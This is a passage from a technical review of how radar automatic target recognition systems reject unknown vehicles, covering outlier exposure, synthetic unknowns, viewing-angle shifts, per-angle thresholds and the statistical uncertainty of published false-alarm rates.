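The gain was very large for Devanagari characters, which look much like the letters the network trained on. The gains were modest when the known objects were photographs, and the entropic loss did slightly worse on house numbers than training without outliers. Multiplying the largest probability by the feature length improved the Objectosphere results in the last two rows to 0.43 and 0.55.

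Objectosphere adds two settings for the developer to choose, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the outlier classes and choosing the settings that best reject the other half. This precaution is sensible for vehicles too, because settings chosen on confusers used in training would favor a network that memorizes them.

### Synthetic unknowns

A developer without suitable outliers can try to generate them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. As both networks improve, the generated images become more realistic. Perfect copies of known targets can't serve as examples of unknown objects, so in 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a generator to produce images near the boundaries between known classes, while training a classifier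 to assign those images low confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method with its standard settings on CIFAR-10. The generated images raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896 but lowered Pd at a Pfa of 0.05 from 0.677 to 0.627. When they then trained the same network on real outliers, AUROC rose to 0.972 and Pd to 0.882. Generators have improved since 2018, but they still learn from whatever images the developer has, so one trained on ten vehicle types has no information about how the radar would image an eleventh.

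Mixing known classes is cheaper. The developer takes images or feature vectors a and b from two different classes and trains the network to treat

m = w·a + (1 - w)·b, with w between 0 and 1

as unknown. A mixture of a tank and a truck lies between the two classes, so this method teaches the network to reject objects in the gaps. In the two-class example with centers at -1 and +1, mixtures would fall mostly around 0. They would say nothing about an object at 10, and where the classes overlap they would also teach the system to reject genuine targets.

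No single source of outliers is best for every task. *RODEO* (2025) compares several on nine image datasets. On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs gave a detection score of 87.3 out of 100, noise 64.4 and blends with photographs 59.4. On CT scans of the head, photographs scored 61.8 and noise 59.0, while synthetic outliers adapted to the scans scored 87.3. On tumor scans, blends scored 76.4 and photographs alone 71.8. On manufactured parts, photographs scored 64.6 and the adapted outliers 61.5. Radar chips look at least as different from photographs as CT scans do, so a large photograph collection is probably a poor source of outliers for ATR.

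Simulation offers another kind of synthetic unknown. A developer can create images of a real confuser, such as a truck, by calculating the echoes from a 3D model of it. The main risk is that simulated and measured chips differ in ways unrelated to the vehicle.

### Simulated confusers and ensembles

Flynn and colleagues trained networks with Objectosphere on SAMPLE+ to reject confusers when measured images are scarce. They trained on simulated chips of the ten mission targets and three in-library confusers, plus a total of 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured chips of these types, or at most about 19 per type. The three in-library confusers shared the label -1. The test set contained all other measured chips, including those of the out-of-library confusers.

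For each amount of measured data, Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks on the same images, starting each from different random weights. Such networks tend to make different mistakes, so combining them can cancel some of the errors. The system rejected a chip when its feature length, averaged over the networks, fell below a threshold. To choose a class label, the researchers either averaged the networks' outputs or trained a small additional network to combine them.

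| Measured training chips | System | AUROC | Naming accuracy, targets only | Overall accuracy with rejection |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | One network | 0.823 | 0.432 | 0.412 |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 0.797 | 0.352 | 0.316 |
| 0 | 25, learned combination | 0.813 | 0.325 | 0.394 |
| 250 | One network | 0.912 | 0.862 | 0.710 |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 0.952 | 0.922 | 0.740 |
| 250 | 25, learned combination | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.763 |

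Adding measured chips helped most. With 250 of them, a single network's naming accuracy doubled and its AUROC rose by 0.089, more than twice the gain from then averaging 25 networks. With no measured chips, averaging made both naming and rejection worse. AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.797, although Flynn and colleagues write that averaging improved it for every amount of measured data. The fall may be partly chance, since the first figure comes from one network and another might have scored lower. It may also have a systematic cause. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, but all 25 had learned the same differences between simulated targets and simulated confusers, and some of those differences don't hold in measured images.

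Even these results depend on simulations that match the real vehicles more closely than Camus and colleagues expect in the field.

An AUROC of 0.952 is compatible with an overall accuracy of only 0.740. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes Pd minus Pfa, where Pd is the share of confusers correctly flagged and Pfa is the share of targets wrongly flagged. If that difference never exceeded j, the AUROC could be at most 1 - (1 - j)²/2. An AUROC of 0.952 therefore guarantees only that the difference is at least 0.69 at some threshold, which a Pd of 0.95 and a Pfa of 0.26 would satisfy. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall in overall accuracy to confusers that the system labeled as one of two particular targets. Richards's template matcher had shown a similar pattern.

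Flynn and colleagues do not make clear which images they used to choose the threshold. They set aside part of the training data for validation, but they describe reading the threshold off the same curve that gives the AUROC, which suggests that they used the test set. Only the test set contains out-of-library confusers. If these were used to choose the threshold, the overall accuracies are somewhat optimistic. Choosing the threshold on the validation data would be a fairer test, although it would rely on only three confuser types.

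Flynn and colleagues also tested on measured chips of the three in-library types, and their published AUROCs apparently pool these with the out-of-library chips. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant's results suggest that such pooling can make performance on new types look better than it is. Flynn and colleagues trained every network with confusers, so their comparison measures the benefit of measured data and ensembling but not that of Objectosphere or the in-library confusers.

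### How the type of unknown changes the result

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, by Nathan Inkawhich of AFRL, directly compares networks trained with and without outliers. Inkawhich first trained a network to extract features from about 100,000 unlabeled radar chips. The network learned to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same chip and different features for different chips, so the training needed no vehicle names. About 90 percent of the chips showed ship-like objects, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle.

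Inkawhich then kept this network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, using between 1 and 25 chips of each of seven MSTAR types. One version trained on these chips alone. The other also used the 100,000 radar chips as outliers, with the uniform-output loss and a λ of 0.5. The unknowns were the three remaining MSTAR types, random noise, handwritten digits, and simulated vehicles on three kinds of ground. The results are averages over 250 runs with random choices, including which types to withhold. The table gives AUROC with 25 chips per type.

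| Unknown objects | Without outliers | With outliers | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Withheld MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 | +0.023 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 | +0.347 |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 0.612 | 0.936 | +0.324 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 | +0.290 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 | +0.736 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 | +0.782 |

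Exposure to outliers helped with every kind of unknown, but it helped least with withheld MSTAR vehicles, which are most like real confusers. AUROC for these vehicles rose from 0.817 to 0.840. If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, that raises Pd at a Pfa of 0.1 only from about 0.50 to 0.55. The benefit was larger with 10 chips per type, where AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.762. Adding target chips helped much more for these vehicles than exposure did, since going from 1 to 25 chips per type raised AUROC by 0.28 with or without exposure.

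The three rows of simulated vehicles also suggest that part of the success came from differences in the ground beneath the vehicles. Their chips come from the same simulated collection but have different backgrounds, and AUROC was 0.101 higher on roads than on grass. MSTAR chips show vehicles on grass, so a road makes any vehicle look unfamiliar, including a tank on the target list.

The large gains on noise and digits are weak evidence that outlier exposure helps with confusers, because a better score can also fix the basic classifier's weakness on noise and digits. Rainey and colleagues used the distance to the nearest training features and flagged all 7,200 noise chips and all 7,200 photographs in their test without any outlier training. A test set that mixes many such easy unknowns with a few vehicles could make outlier exposure look much more useful than it is.

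On the full ten-type test with 25 chips per type, training with outliers lowered accuracy in naming vehicle types from 90.6 to 89.3 percent, and the network trained with them gave known vehicles at a new viewing angle scores about as low as those of unknown vehicles.

### General rejection or resemblance to the training outliers

Some results suggest that a network trained to reject some unknown objects can learn to reject other kinds too. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a digit classifier with natural photographs as outliers, it got better at detecting emojis, which look like neither digits nor photographs. Inkawhich's classifier, trained with ships and other radar targets as outliers, learned to reject handwritten digits. In both cases, though, the unknown objects in the test were very different from the known ones, so the network could reject them without having learned where the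 known classes end.

When unknown objects look like the known classes, it matters more that the training examples of unknowns resemble them. With digits as the known classes, Dhamija and colleagues found that training on letters helped the network reject photographs, but training on photographs did not help it reject letters. A network has to learn details of shape to separate digits from letters, whereas it can separate digits from photographs by texture or brightness, which do not help with letters. Ship images may have the same weakness as training examples for a network that classifies armored vehicles, because the network can recognize many ship chips by the surrounding sea and never learn how an unlisted truck differs from a ZIL-131.

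This would also explain why ship outliers raised Pd by only about 0.05 in Inkawhich's test, according to the bell-curve estimate, while Zelnio, Ross and Bryant's confuser models raised it by 0.25 at the same Pfa. The comparison is rough because the two systems differed in almost every other respect.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method fails when the known data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. Both conditions occur in ATR, because one vehicle produces very different images as it turns, and an unlisted armored carrier may differ from a listed one in only a few bright points. The same paper found that random photographs were not very informative outliers for detecting defects in manufactured parts, where an anomaly may be only a scratch.

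Using only close outliers is not enough either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest unknowns improved but detection of noise became slightly worse. A developer would therefore want both vehicles that closely resemble the targets and a broader mix of other objects. Researchers have not settled how broad the mix should be, even in fields with far more data. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods for spotting unfamiliar objects on roads, notes that researchers use different outlier collections and have done little work on how the choice affects detection.

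### Available radar outliers

Inkawhich's pool combined eight public radar collections: SAR-Ships, HRSID, FUSAR, SSDD, LS-SSDD, Dual-Pol Ships, SRSDD and CVDome. The first seven consist mainly of ships, the easiest radar targets to collect in large numbers from satellites, while CVDome covers civilian vehicles. The pool is large and varied in sensors and resolution, but few of its images show objects that are hard for a ground-target system to reject.

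ATRNet-STAR offers much closer outliers. It has 40 civilian vehicle types. Hendrycks and colleagues saw little improvement on photographs beyond about 30 outlier types, though radar vehicles may need more or fewer. Shaya counts 97,375 distinct chips in the public release, about half the published total, which includes each image twice in different coordinates. The chips cover five scenes, two radar bands, four polarizations and depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees.

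If a developer combined MSTAR targets with ATRNet-STAR outliers, every target would come from one radar in the 1990s and every outlier from a newer one, so the network could minimize its loss by learning to tell the two collections apart. It would then reject almost every ATRNet-STAR chip but might still accept a delivery van imaged by the same radar as the targets. The ground around the vehicles makes the collections easier to tell apart. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every ATRNet-STAR chip and still identified its type 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

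Pretraining on more radar images doesn't necessarily help. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it identified 79.2 percent of MSTAR chips from the surrounding ground, compared with 73.3 percent for a network pretrained on photographs. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that radar pretraining teaches a network to represent terrain texture especially well.

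Blanking the ground in both target and outlier images would remove one difference between collections, but differences in resolution, noise and processing would remain. Simulating the targets and confusers with the same software would remove those too, but would introduce the mismatch with measured images that Flynn and colleagues encountered. Researchers could also take all the vehicles from ATRNet-STAR, using 10 types as targets, 20 as outliers and 10 as unknowns in the same scenes. Training once with only buses as outliers and once with a mixture of cars, trucks and buses would then show how closely a confuser has to resemble the training outliers for the network to reject it.

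## Known vehicles seen under new conditions

Withheld-class tests change the vehicle but keep almost everything else the same, including the depression angle. In use, the depression angle depends on the flight, and the terrain is often missing from the training chips. A T-72 seen at 30 degrees can then score as low as an unlisted truck because neither looks much like the training chips. The system should reject the truck, which is a confuser, but rejecting the T-72 lowers Pd because it is still a target. Machine-learning researchers call a new type of object a semantic shift and a change of conditions a covariate shift.

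The formula for the best rejection score shows what the developer lacks. Let p₀(x) be the density of known vehicles under the training conditions, p₁(x) their density under new conditions, and w the share of known vehicles that the system meets under new conditions. With u(x) for the density of unknown objects, the best score is

[(1 - w)·p₀(x) + w·p₁(x)] / u(x)

Training chips give an estimate of p₀ but not of p₁. A score based on p₀ alone is low wherever training chips are rare, even if known vehicles under new conditions are common there.

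Classifiers can still name known vehicles correctly after a moderate change of angle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf averaged published results for methods trained on three MSTAR vehicle types at 17 degrees, and found an accuracy of 98.15 percent at 30 degrees and 76.32 percent at 45 degrees. Rejection, however, can already fail at 30 degrees.

### The trade-off at 30 degrees

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich compared the scores of known vehicles at 15 degrees, known vehicles at 30 degrees and withheld vehicles at the usual angle. The version of the classifier trained with outliers separated known from withheld vehicles fairly well at the usual angle. But known vehicles at 30 degrees scored about as low as withheld ones, so no threshold could keep most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees and reject most of the withheld ones.

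Inkawhich shows these scores only as a plot, but the same study's AUROC of 0.840 for withheld vehicles allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the scores of known and withheld vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 80 percent of known vehicles at the usual angle accepts about 29 percent of withheld ones. If known vehicles at 30 degrees score exactly like withheld ones, the same threshold accepts only about 29 percent of them. Lowering it until it accepts 80 percent of the known vehicles at 30 degrees raises Pfa to 0.80.

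With four types and 25 training chips per type, the classifier still named 81 percent of vehicles correctly at the new angle of 30 degrees. The way Inkawhich computed the score helps explain the difference. Inkawhich divided the network's outputs by 100 before the softmax, so the score depends almost entirely on how far the largest output exceeds the average. A new angle can shrink that gap without changing which type has the largest output.

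Detectors for photographs have the same weakness. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), known objects in corrupted photographs scored lower overall than objects of new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the problem partly to benchmarks that leave out known objects under changed conditions or count them as unknown. It also found that simple low-level image statistics detect changed conditions almost perfectly. A method can therefore do well on unknowns from a different collection without learning anything about the objects.

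The trade-off does not appear in every system. Wang and colleagues trained on six MSTAR types and tested their method at the usual angle, on different versions of the vehicles, and at a new depression angle. The results below are for their largest training set.

| Test | Pd | Pfa | Naming accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual angle | 0.979 | 0.004 | 98.5% |
| Different vehicle versions | 0.946 | 0.009 | 98.3% |
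| New depression angle | 0.970 | 0.080 | 89.1% |

At the new angle, the probability of false alarm (Pfa) rose twentyfold and the system misidentified more known vehicles. An operator monitoring only the probability of detection (Pd) would have missed both problems, because the system still accepted nearly all known vehicles.

Wang and colleagues do not list the vehicles in this test. MSTAR has public chips of only a few types at steep angles, so one or two confusers could account for the rise in Pfa. The ground may also have contributed. The three types that researchers usually test at 30 degrees (the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4) all come from Eglin, so differences between the two collection sites would no longer have helped the network reject unknowns.

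### Flagged images that the network names correctly

Rainey and colleagues asked whether a network fails on the images that a rejection score flags. They trained 50 networks, each from different random weights, on 806 simulated SAMPLE chips of ten vehicle types. To help the networks classify measured images, they added strong random noise to the training chips, with a standard deviation of 1.2 on pixel values ranging from -1 to 1. In a preliminary search, networks trained with noise classified between 73 and 92 percent of measured validation chips correctly, compared with between 11 and 26 percent for networks trained without it.

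To flag unusual images, they used a nearest-neighbor method:

1. Pass a reference set of noisy simulated chips through the network and take each chip's 256 features from the last layer but one.
2. Scale each feature vector to length 1 and measure its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99 percent of reference chips do not exceed.
4. Treat a new chip the same way, and flag it if its distance to its k-th nearest reference chip is above the threshold.

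The threshold should therefore flag about 1 percent of images like those in training. Values of 1, 10 and 100 for k gave broadly similar results. The table uses k = 1 and shows two of the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely. Of the 50 networks, network A had the lowest accuracy on measured validation chips and network D the highest.

| Test chips | A: flagged | A: flagged chips named correctly | D: flagged | D: flagged chips named correctly |
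|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.6% | 82.7% | 1.6% | 74.4% |
| Simulated, clean | 66.2% | 98.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Measured, 13.5° to 17.5° | 30.2% | 52.2% | 32.1% | 77.8% |
| Measured, about 30° | 87.7% | 25.0% | 95.6% | 79.8% |

The clean simulated chips show the same vehicles as the training set, but without the added noise. Network A flagged two-thirds of them, and rejecting those would have discarded 875 correct answers to avoid 16 wrong ones. The flags were more useful on measured chips at the usual angles, where rejecting the flagged chips would have avoided 194 of network A's 417 errors but discarded 212 of its 928 correct answers.

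At about 30 degrees, both networks flagged nearly every chip, but network A classified only 26 percent of all the chips correctly, compared with 81 percent for network D. Rejecting the flagged chips would have discarded mostly wrong labels from A but mostly correct ones from D, and this difference could not be seen from the share of chips flagged.

Rainey and colleagues also checked whether networks that accepted more of a test set named its vehicles more accurately. Across all 50 networks, with k = 1, the correlation was 0.36 for measured chips at the usual angles, 0.26 for clean simulated chips, -0.13 for noisy simulated chips and 0.02 for measured chips at about 30 degrees. Only the 0.36 correlation was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in accuracy. They conclude that their method is not a good way to find data on which a network cannot do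 its task.

That conclusion is well supported for the clean simulated chips. The evidence at 30 degrees is weaker because it comes from 114 chips of two vehicle types, on which the 50 networks' accuracies ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 percent. The correlations also compare whole networks, so they could miss a relationship between individual images within one network, such as the one network A showed on measured chips. The experiment measures how many known vehicles the threshold would reject, but because the only unknowns were photographs and noise, it doesn't measure how many unlisted trucks a looser threshold would accept.

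### What a rejection should mean

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should ever reject a known object because conditions have changed. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define full-spectrum detection as accepting known classes under both familiar and changed conditions while rejecting new classes. If dogs are a known class, for example, the detector should accept a blurry photograph of one. The researchers found full-spectrum detection a significant challenge for all current approaches. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes make the classification task ill-posed, and that a safe system has to detect those changes even when the class is known.

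A third position is failure detection, which *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines as accepting an image only if the object belongs to a known class and the classifier names it correctly. By this standard, network D should accept most of the 30-degree chips and network A should reject most of them.

Failure detection suits ATR because it does not reward a system for accepting a tank and calling it a truck. However, it treats two different kinds of rejection alike. An analyst can ignore a rejected tractor, but a possible tank that the system cannot identify from a steep angle deserves a closer look or another radar pass. If the system reports only "rejected", the analyst cannot tell which case it is.

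### ATRNet-STAR and gaps in the library

ATRNet-STAR covers 40 civilian vehicle types at four depression angles and has far more vehicles at steep angles than MSTAR. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building it, using an airborne radar with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimeters, compared with 30 for MSTAR. *ATRNet-STAR* notes that the vehicles, unlike those in MSTAR, are not always centered in the chips. The scenes are sandstone, bare soil, a factory, an urban area and woodland.

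A change of location alone can sharply reduce recognition accuracy on this data set. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out chips from the training scenes but 22.8 percent on the new scenes. Blanking out the surrounding ground in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent. The unfamiliar ground therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it had other causes.

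Depression angle matters almost as much. Shaya trained each network on 230 chips per vehicle type and tested it at depression angles absent from training. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The MSTAR average for a 13-degree change was much higher, at 98 percent, but identifying one of three military vehicles is easier than identifying one of 40 similar civilian ones.

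Real libraries cover some vehicles at more angles than others. Shaya simulated this by dividing the 40 types into four groups of ten and leaving each group in turn out of the training data at the test angle. Those ten types had 230 training chips each, all at one other angle. The remaining 30 types each had 115 chips at that angle and 115 at the test angle. For comparison, Shaya also trained networks with no chips of any type at the test angle.

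| Training angle of missing types | Test angle | Accuracy, no type has the test angle | Accuracy on missing types, others have it | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Missing-type chips given the name of one of those 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding training chips of other vehicles at the test angle made the network worse at recognizing the types that had none at that angle. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those types fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, and about 98 percent of the errors named one of the 30 types with chips at the test angle. Random errors would name one of those 30 only about three-quarters of the time. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat how vehicles look at that angle as evidence for the types it has seen there.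 The network still seems competent when it is checked only on those 30 types.

Classification was forced, meaning the network had to choose one of 40 names and could not reject anything, so the 89.5 percent is not a Pfa. Shaya calls the errors confident identifications, but the experiment scored only the chosen names and did not report confidence. A rejection threshold might have caught some of the errors.

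A rejection rule based on a nearest-neighbor score may not catch most of these errors. Before the library has any chips at 60 degrees, a vehicle at that angle lies far from every stored image, and the system will probably reject it. Once 30 types have chips there, a known vehicle with no chips at that angle may lie close to one of them and be given the wrong name. An unlisted vehicle could be misnamed in the same way. Filling a library unevenly might therefore replace rejections with false names. Adding a rejection score to Shaya's experiment would be enough to test this.

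### Thresholds for each angle

The radar's depression angle is always known, so a system can use a different threshold at each angle. This could weaken Inkawhich's trade-off, which assumes one threshold for all images. The trade-off also compares known vehicles at 30 degrees with withheld vehicles at the usual angle, whereas in use the confusers in a 30-degree image are also seen at 30 degrees.

If changing the angle lowers the scores of withheld vehicles as much as those of known ones, a lower threshold for 30-degree images in the bell-curve example would accept 80 percent of known vehicles and 29 percent of withheld ones, the same as at the usual angle. If the scores of withheld vehicles do not change, the two groups overlap completely and no threshold separates them. Inkawhich's comparison did not include withheld vehicles at 30 degrees, so it does not show which of these occurs.

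Richards uses a version of this idea, because shifting and rescaling each template's scores has the same effect as giving every narrow range of azimuths its own threshold. But the test on SAMPLE is weak evidence for the idea. Richards did not report a run without the adjustment, and SAMPLE covers only a narrow range of depression angles. The adjustment also used only ten measured chips per target, fewer than one for each of its 14 azimuth ranges.

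Setting the threshold for any condition requires images of targets or confusers under that condition, which is a general obstacle. A threshold also cannot correct the names the network assigns. Where the network names only 26 percent of vehicles correctly, accepting more of them mainly produces more wrong names.

### Denser libraries and deferring to an analyst

Developers can also collect training images closer to the angles they expect. Shaya's results suggest that closeness matters more than the number of training angles. With the total number of chips fixed and the nearest training angle 15 degrees away, accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. More angles might help if each added chips, which Shaya did not test.

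Altering the training images costs less than flying more missions. Zhang and colleagues found in tests on photographs that several ways of distorting training images improved rejection, both with and without changed conditions. But this approach may have a drawback. In an experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the noise that helped networks identify measured vehicles also made clean simulated chips look unusual.

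Shaya proposes a rule that does not require a better network. For each candidate type, the rule finds the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the library, and defers to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya did not test it, and choosing the candidates is difficult. Checking only the type that the network names would miss most of the errors in the partial-library experiment, because the network usually named a type with no gap. Checking all 40 types would send every 60-degree image to an analyst if the library lacked that angle for even one type. The rule needs another way to narrow the candidates, such as the vehicle's length. It also does not address new terrain or a new sensor.

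### Letting the boundary move

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, adjust the boundary while the system is running. Their method, DART, relies on the idea that a change such as fog affects known and unknown objects alike, so the two groups move through feature space but stay apart. DART keeps one average feature vector for images that it takes to be known and another for those that it takes to be unknown. If d_K and d_U are an image's distances from these two averages, its score is

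s = d_U / (d_K + d_U)

The score is high for images close to the known average. After each batch, DART splits the scores into two groups and moves each average toward the mean of its group. It uses the maximum softmax score to make the first split, and later to check that the two averages have not swapped.

On ordinary photographs, a nearest-neighbor score had an average AUROC of 0.759. When Lee and colleagues corrupted both the known and the unknown images with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects, the average dropped to 0.378. That is worse than chance, so corrupted known objects tended to look less like the training data than corrupted unknown ones. DART's AUROC fell only from 0.961 to 0.891. This is good evidence that known and unknown objects can stay separable after a fixed score has failed. Separate thresholds for each angle would be worth having in that situation.

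DART's advantage depended on the unknowns, however. On the hardest of the five sets, its AUROC on corrupted images was 0.666, compared with 0.658 for the next-best method. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five sets of unknowns in one stream, DART's AUROC fell to 0.681 even without corruption. They consider such mixtures rare in practice, but a road can easily carry cars, buses, trucks and farm machinery at once.

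The main tests also used batches that were half known and half unknown. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only one image in a hundred is unknown, provided the two averages have settled first. Military imagery is likely to have the opposite imbalance, with many civilian vehicles and few or no targets. Because DART splits every batch into two groups, on a road with no military vehicles it could mistake some civilian vehicles for known targets and move the known-target average toward them.

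## How far false-alarm estimates can be trusted

A published probability of false alarm (Pfa), such as 0.092, is measured on particular image chips of particular vehicles. Using it to predict how often a system will mistake non-target vehicles on a given road for targets requires assumptions about how well those chips represent the vehicles there. Estimating how likely a single target declaration is to be correct also requires a guess at how common targets are.

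### One vehicle and 174 chips

The 0.092 false-alarm rate comes from Richards's test of a Sandia template matcher, in which the ZSU-23-4 was the only confuser. Richards gives rates but no counts. *X-Fake* (2024), a paper on evaluating simulated radar images, lists 174 SAMPLE chips of the ZSU-23-4, and Richards's rates fit that total. With 174 chips, the matcher labeled one as one target and 15 as another, and rejected 158, so the estimate is based on 16 false declarations.

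If the chips are independent, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n chips is

SE = √[p(1 - p)/n] = √(0.092 × 0.908 / 174) = 0.022

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson formula, which works better for small proportions, gives an interval of 5.7 to 14.4 percent.

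However, the chips are not independent. SAMPLE covers only 70 degrees of azimuth, so it has about two and a half ZSU-23-4 chips per degree, taken at slightly different depression angles. Shaya calls chips of one vehicle at neighboring azimuths near-duplicates, and never splits them at random between training and test because nearly the same image would end up in both. The term "near-duplicates" may be slightly too strong. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) points out that a turn of a few degrees noticeably changes the grainy speckle in a radar image, so neighboring chips are probably similar but not copies.

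Correlated errors can make the interval much wider. Suppose the matcher's errors are correlated within each five-degree range of azimuth, the width of Richards's templates, but not between ranges. If each range contains m chips and their errors have a correlation of ρ, n chips carry as much information as n / [1 + (m - 1)ρ] independent ones.

| Correlation within five degrees | Equivalent independent chips | 95% interval for Pfa |
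|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 174 | 6% to 14% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 3% to 26% |
| 1 | 14 | 2% to 34% |

Richards's slides don't contain the chip-by-chip results needed to estimate ρ, so the right row is unknown.

All three intervals also describe a single vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* lists one serial number per type, and Camus and colleagues note that SAMPLE has no variants of any type. Another ZSU-23-4 with different equipment could behave differently. Novak and colleagues' 1997 test of a template matcher included two T-72s not used for training. The matcher wrongly rejected 39 of 255 images of the tank with fuel drums on the back, but 4 of 251 images of the tank without side skirts. Those tanks were targets, but extra equipment changes a confuser's image in the same way.

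### Few confuser types

Differences between vehicle types can be even larger. The same 1997 test had two confusers, the HMMWV (Humvee, a light military vehicle) and the M35 cargo truck. The table gives the share of images that the matcher accepted as one of its ten targets. It accepted 94 to 97 percent of images of actual targets at every resolution.

| Image resolution | HMMWV | M35 | Both pooled |
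|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 m | 23% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.5 m | 75% | 5% | 39% |
| 1.0 m | 91% | 31% | 61% |

At the finest resolution, there were 61 false declarations in 499 images of the two vehicles combined. Treating the images as independent gives an interval of 9.6 to 15.4 percent, which contains neither vehicle's own rate. The interval would be reasonable for new images of these two vehicles in equal numbers, but it is of very little use for estimating the rate for a third vehicle.

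Testing only a few confuser types leaves the average Pfa uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester collects 300 chips of each of three confuser types and measures Pfas of 2, 5 and 35 percent, which average 14 percent. Treating all 900 chips as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way. But an estimate for confuser types in general is based on a sample of only three types. Their rates have a standard deviation of 18.2 points, so the standard error of the average is 18.2/√3, or 10.5 points. With only three values, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of about two, so the margin is about 45 points.

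More chips of the same vehicles would hardly help. With K types and n independent chips of each, the variance of the average Pfa is roughly

σ²/K + v/(K·n)

where σ² is the variance of the true Pfa between types and v is the average of p(1 - p) within them. In the example, the first term is about 110 squared percentage points and the second about 1. Quadrupling the number of chips would reduce the standard error by less than 1 percent. If the spread between types stayed the same, testing ten types would bring the margin down to about 13 points, and a margin of 5 points would take 54 types.

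The interval from -31 to 59 percent can't be taken literally, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the three values are too lopsided to fit one. A cruder argument assumes only that the types are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the tested types and the next one by Pfa is equally likely. After K types have been tested, the next one then has a 1 in K + 1 chance of having a higher Pfa than all of them. That chance is one in two after a test on one confuser, such as Richards's, and one in four after three types. It takes 19 types to reduce it to one in twenty.

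Both calculations assume that the tested vehicle types are a random sample of those the system will meet. In practice, testers use what they have, and no formula for sampling error can correct for MSTAR's shortage of civilian vehicles.

The average also gives each type the same weight, although some types are more common in traffic than others. The overall Pfa in use is Σ w_k·Pfa_k, where w_k is the share of non-targets that belong to type k. If the type with a Pfa of 35 percent makes up 80 percent of the traffic and the other two share the rest equally, the overall Pfa rises from 14 to 29 percent. If that type is absent and the other two are equally common, it falls to 3.5 percent. If testers publish the rate for each type, users can calculate the overall Pfa for their own area.

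### The chance that a declared object is a target

Even an exact Pfa doesn't give the probability that a declared object is a target. Suppose an area contains N targets and r non-targets for every target. The system declares Pd·N targets and Pfa·r·N non-targets, so the share of declared objects that are targets is

P(target | declared) = Pd / (Pd + r·Pfa)

Richards's matcher had a probability of detection (Pd) of 0.516.

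| Non-targets per target | Share of declared objects that are targets |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 5% |

Requiring the correct type name as well lowers the middle figure to 32 percent. The matcher performs equally well in all three rows. A declaration multiplies the odds that an object is a target by Pd/Pfa, here 5.6, whatever the odds were beforehand. Odds of 1 to 1 become 5.6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 100 become about 1 to 18.

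Uncertainty in Pfa makes the share of declarations that are correct uncertain too. At ten non-targets per target, that share is between 26 and 47 percent for the Pfa interval of 6 to 14 percent, which assumes independent chips, and between 13 and 73 percent for the interval of 2 to 34 percent.

The ratio r is often even less certain than Pfa, and Bray and Erteza note that an identifier needs it to calculate confidence correctly. Dudgeon discusses a similar "problem of priors" for the probabilities of different target types. According to Dudgeon, these are generally unknowable, so an analyst has to guess them and hope, or check, that the answer doesn't depend much on the guess. Military doctrine can sometimes improve the guess. The answer does depend heavily on the ratio of targets to non-targets, as the drop from 85 to 5 percent shows.

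Suppose non-targets outnumber targets a hundred to one, and a user wants 90 percent of declared objects to be targets. With Pd still at 0.516, Pfa would have to be below 0.0006. A tester would need about 5,200 independent non-target chips with no false declarations to show this with 95 percent confidence.

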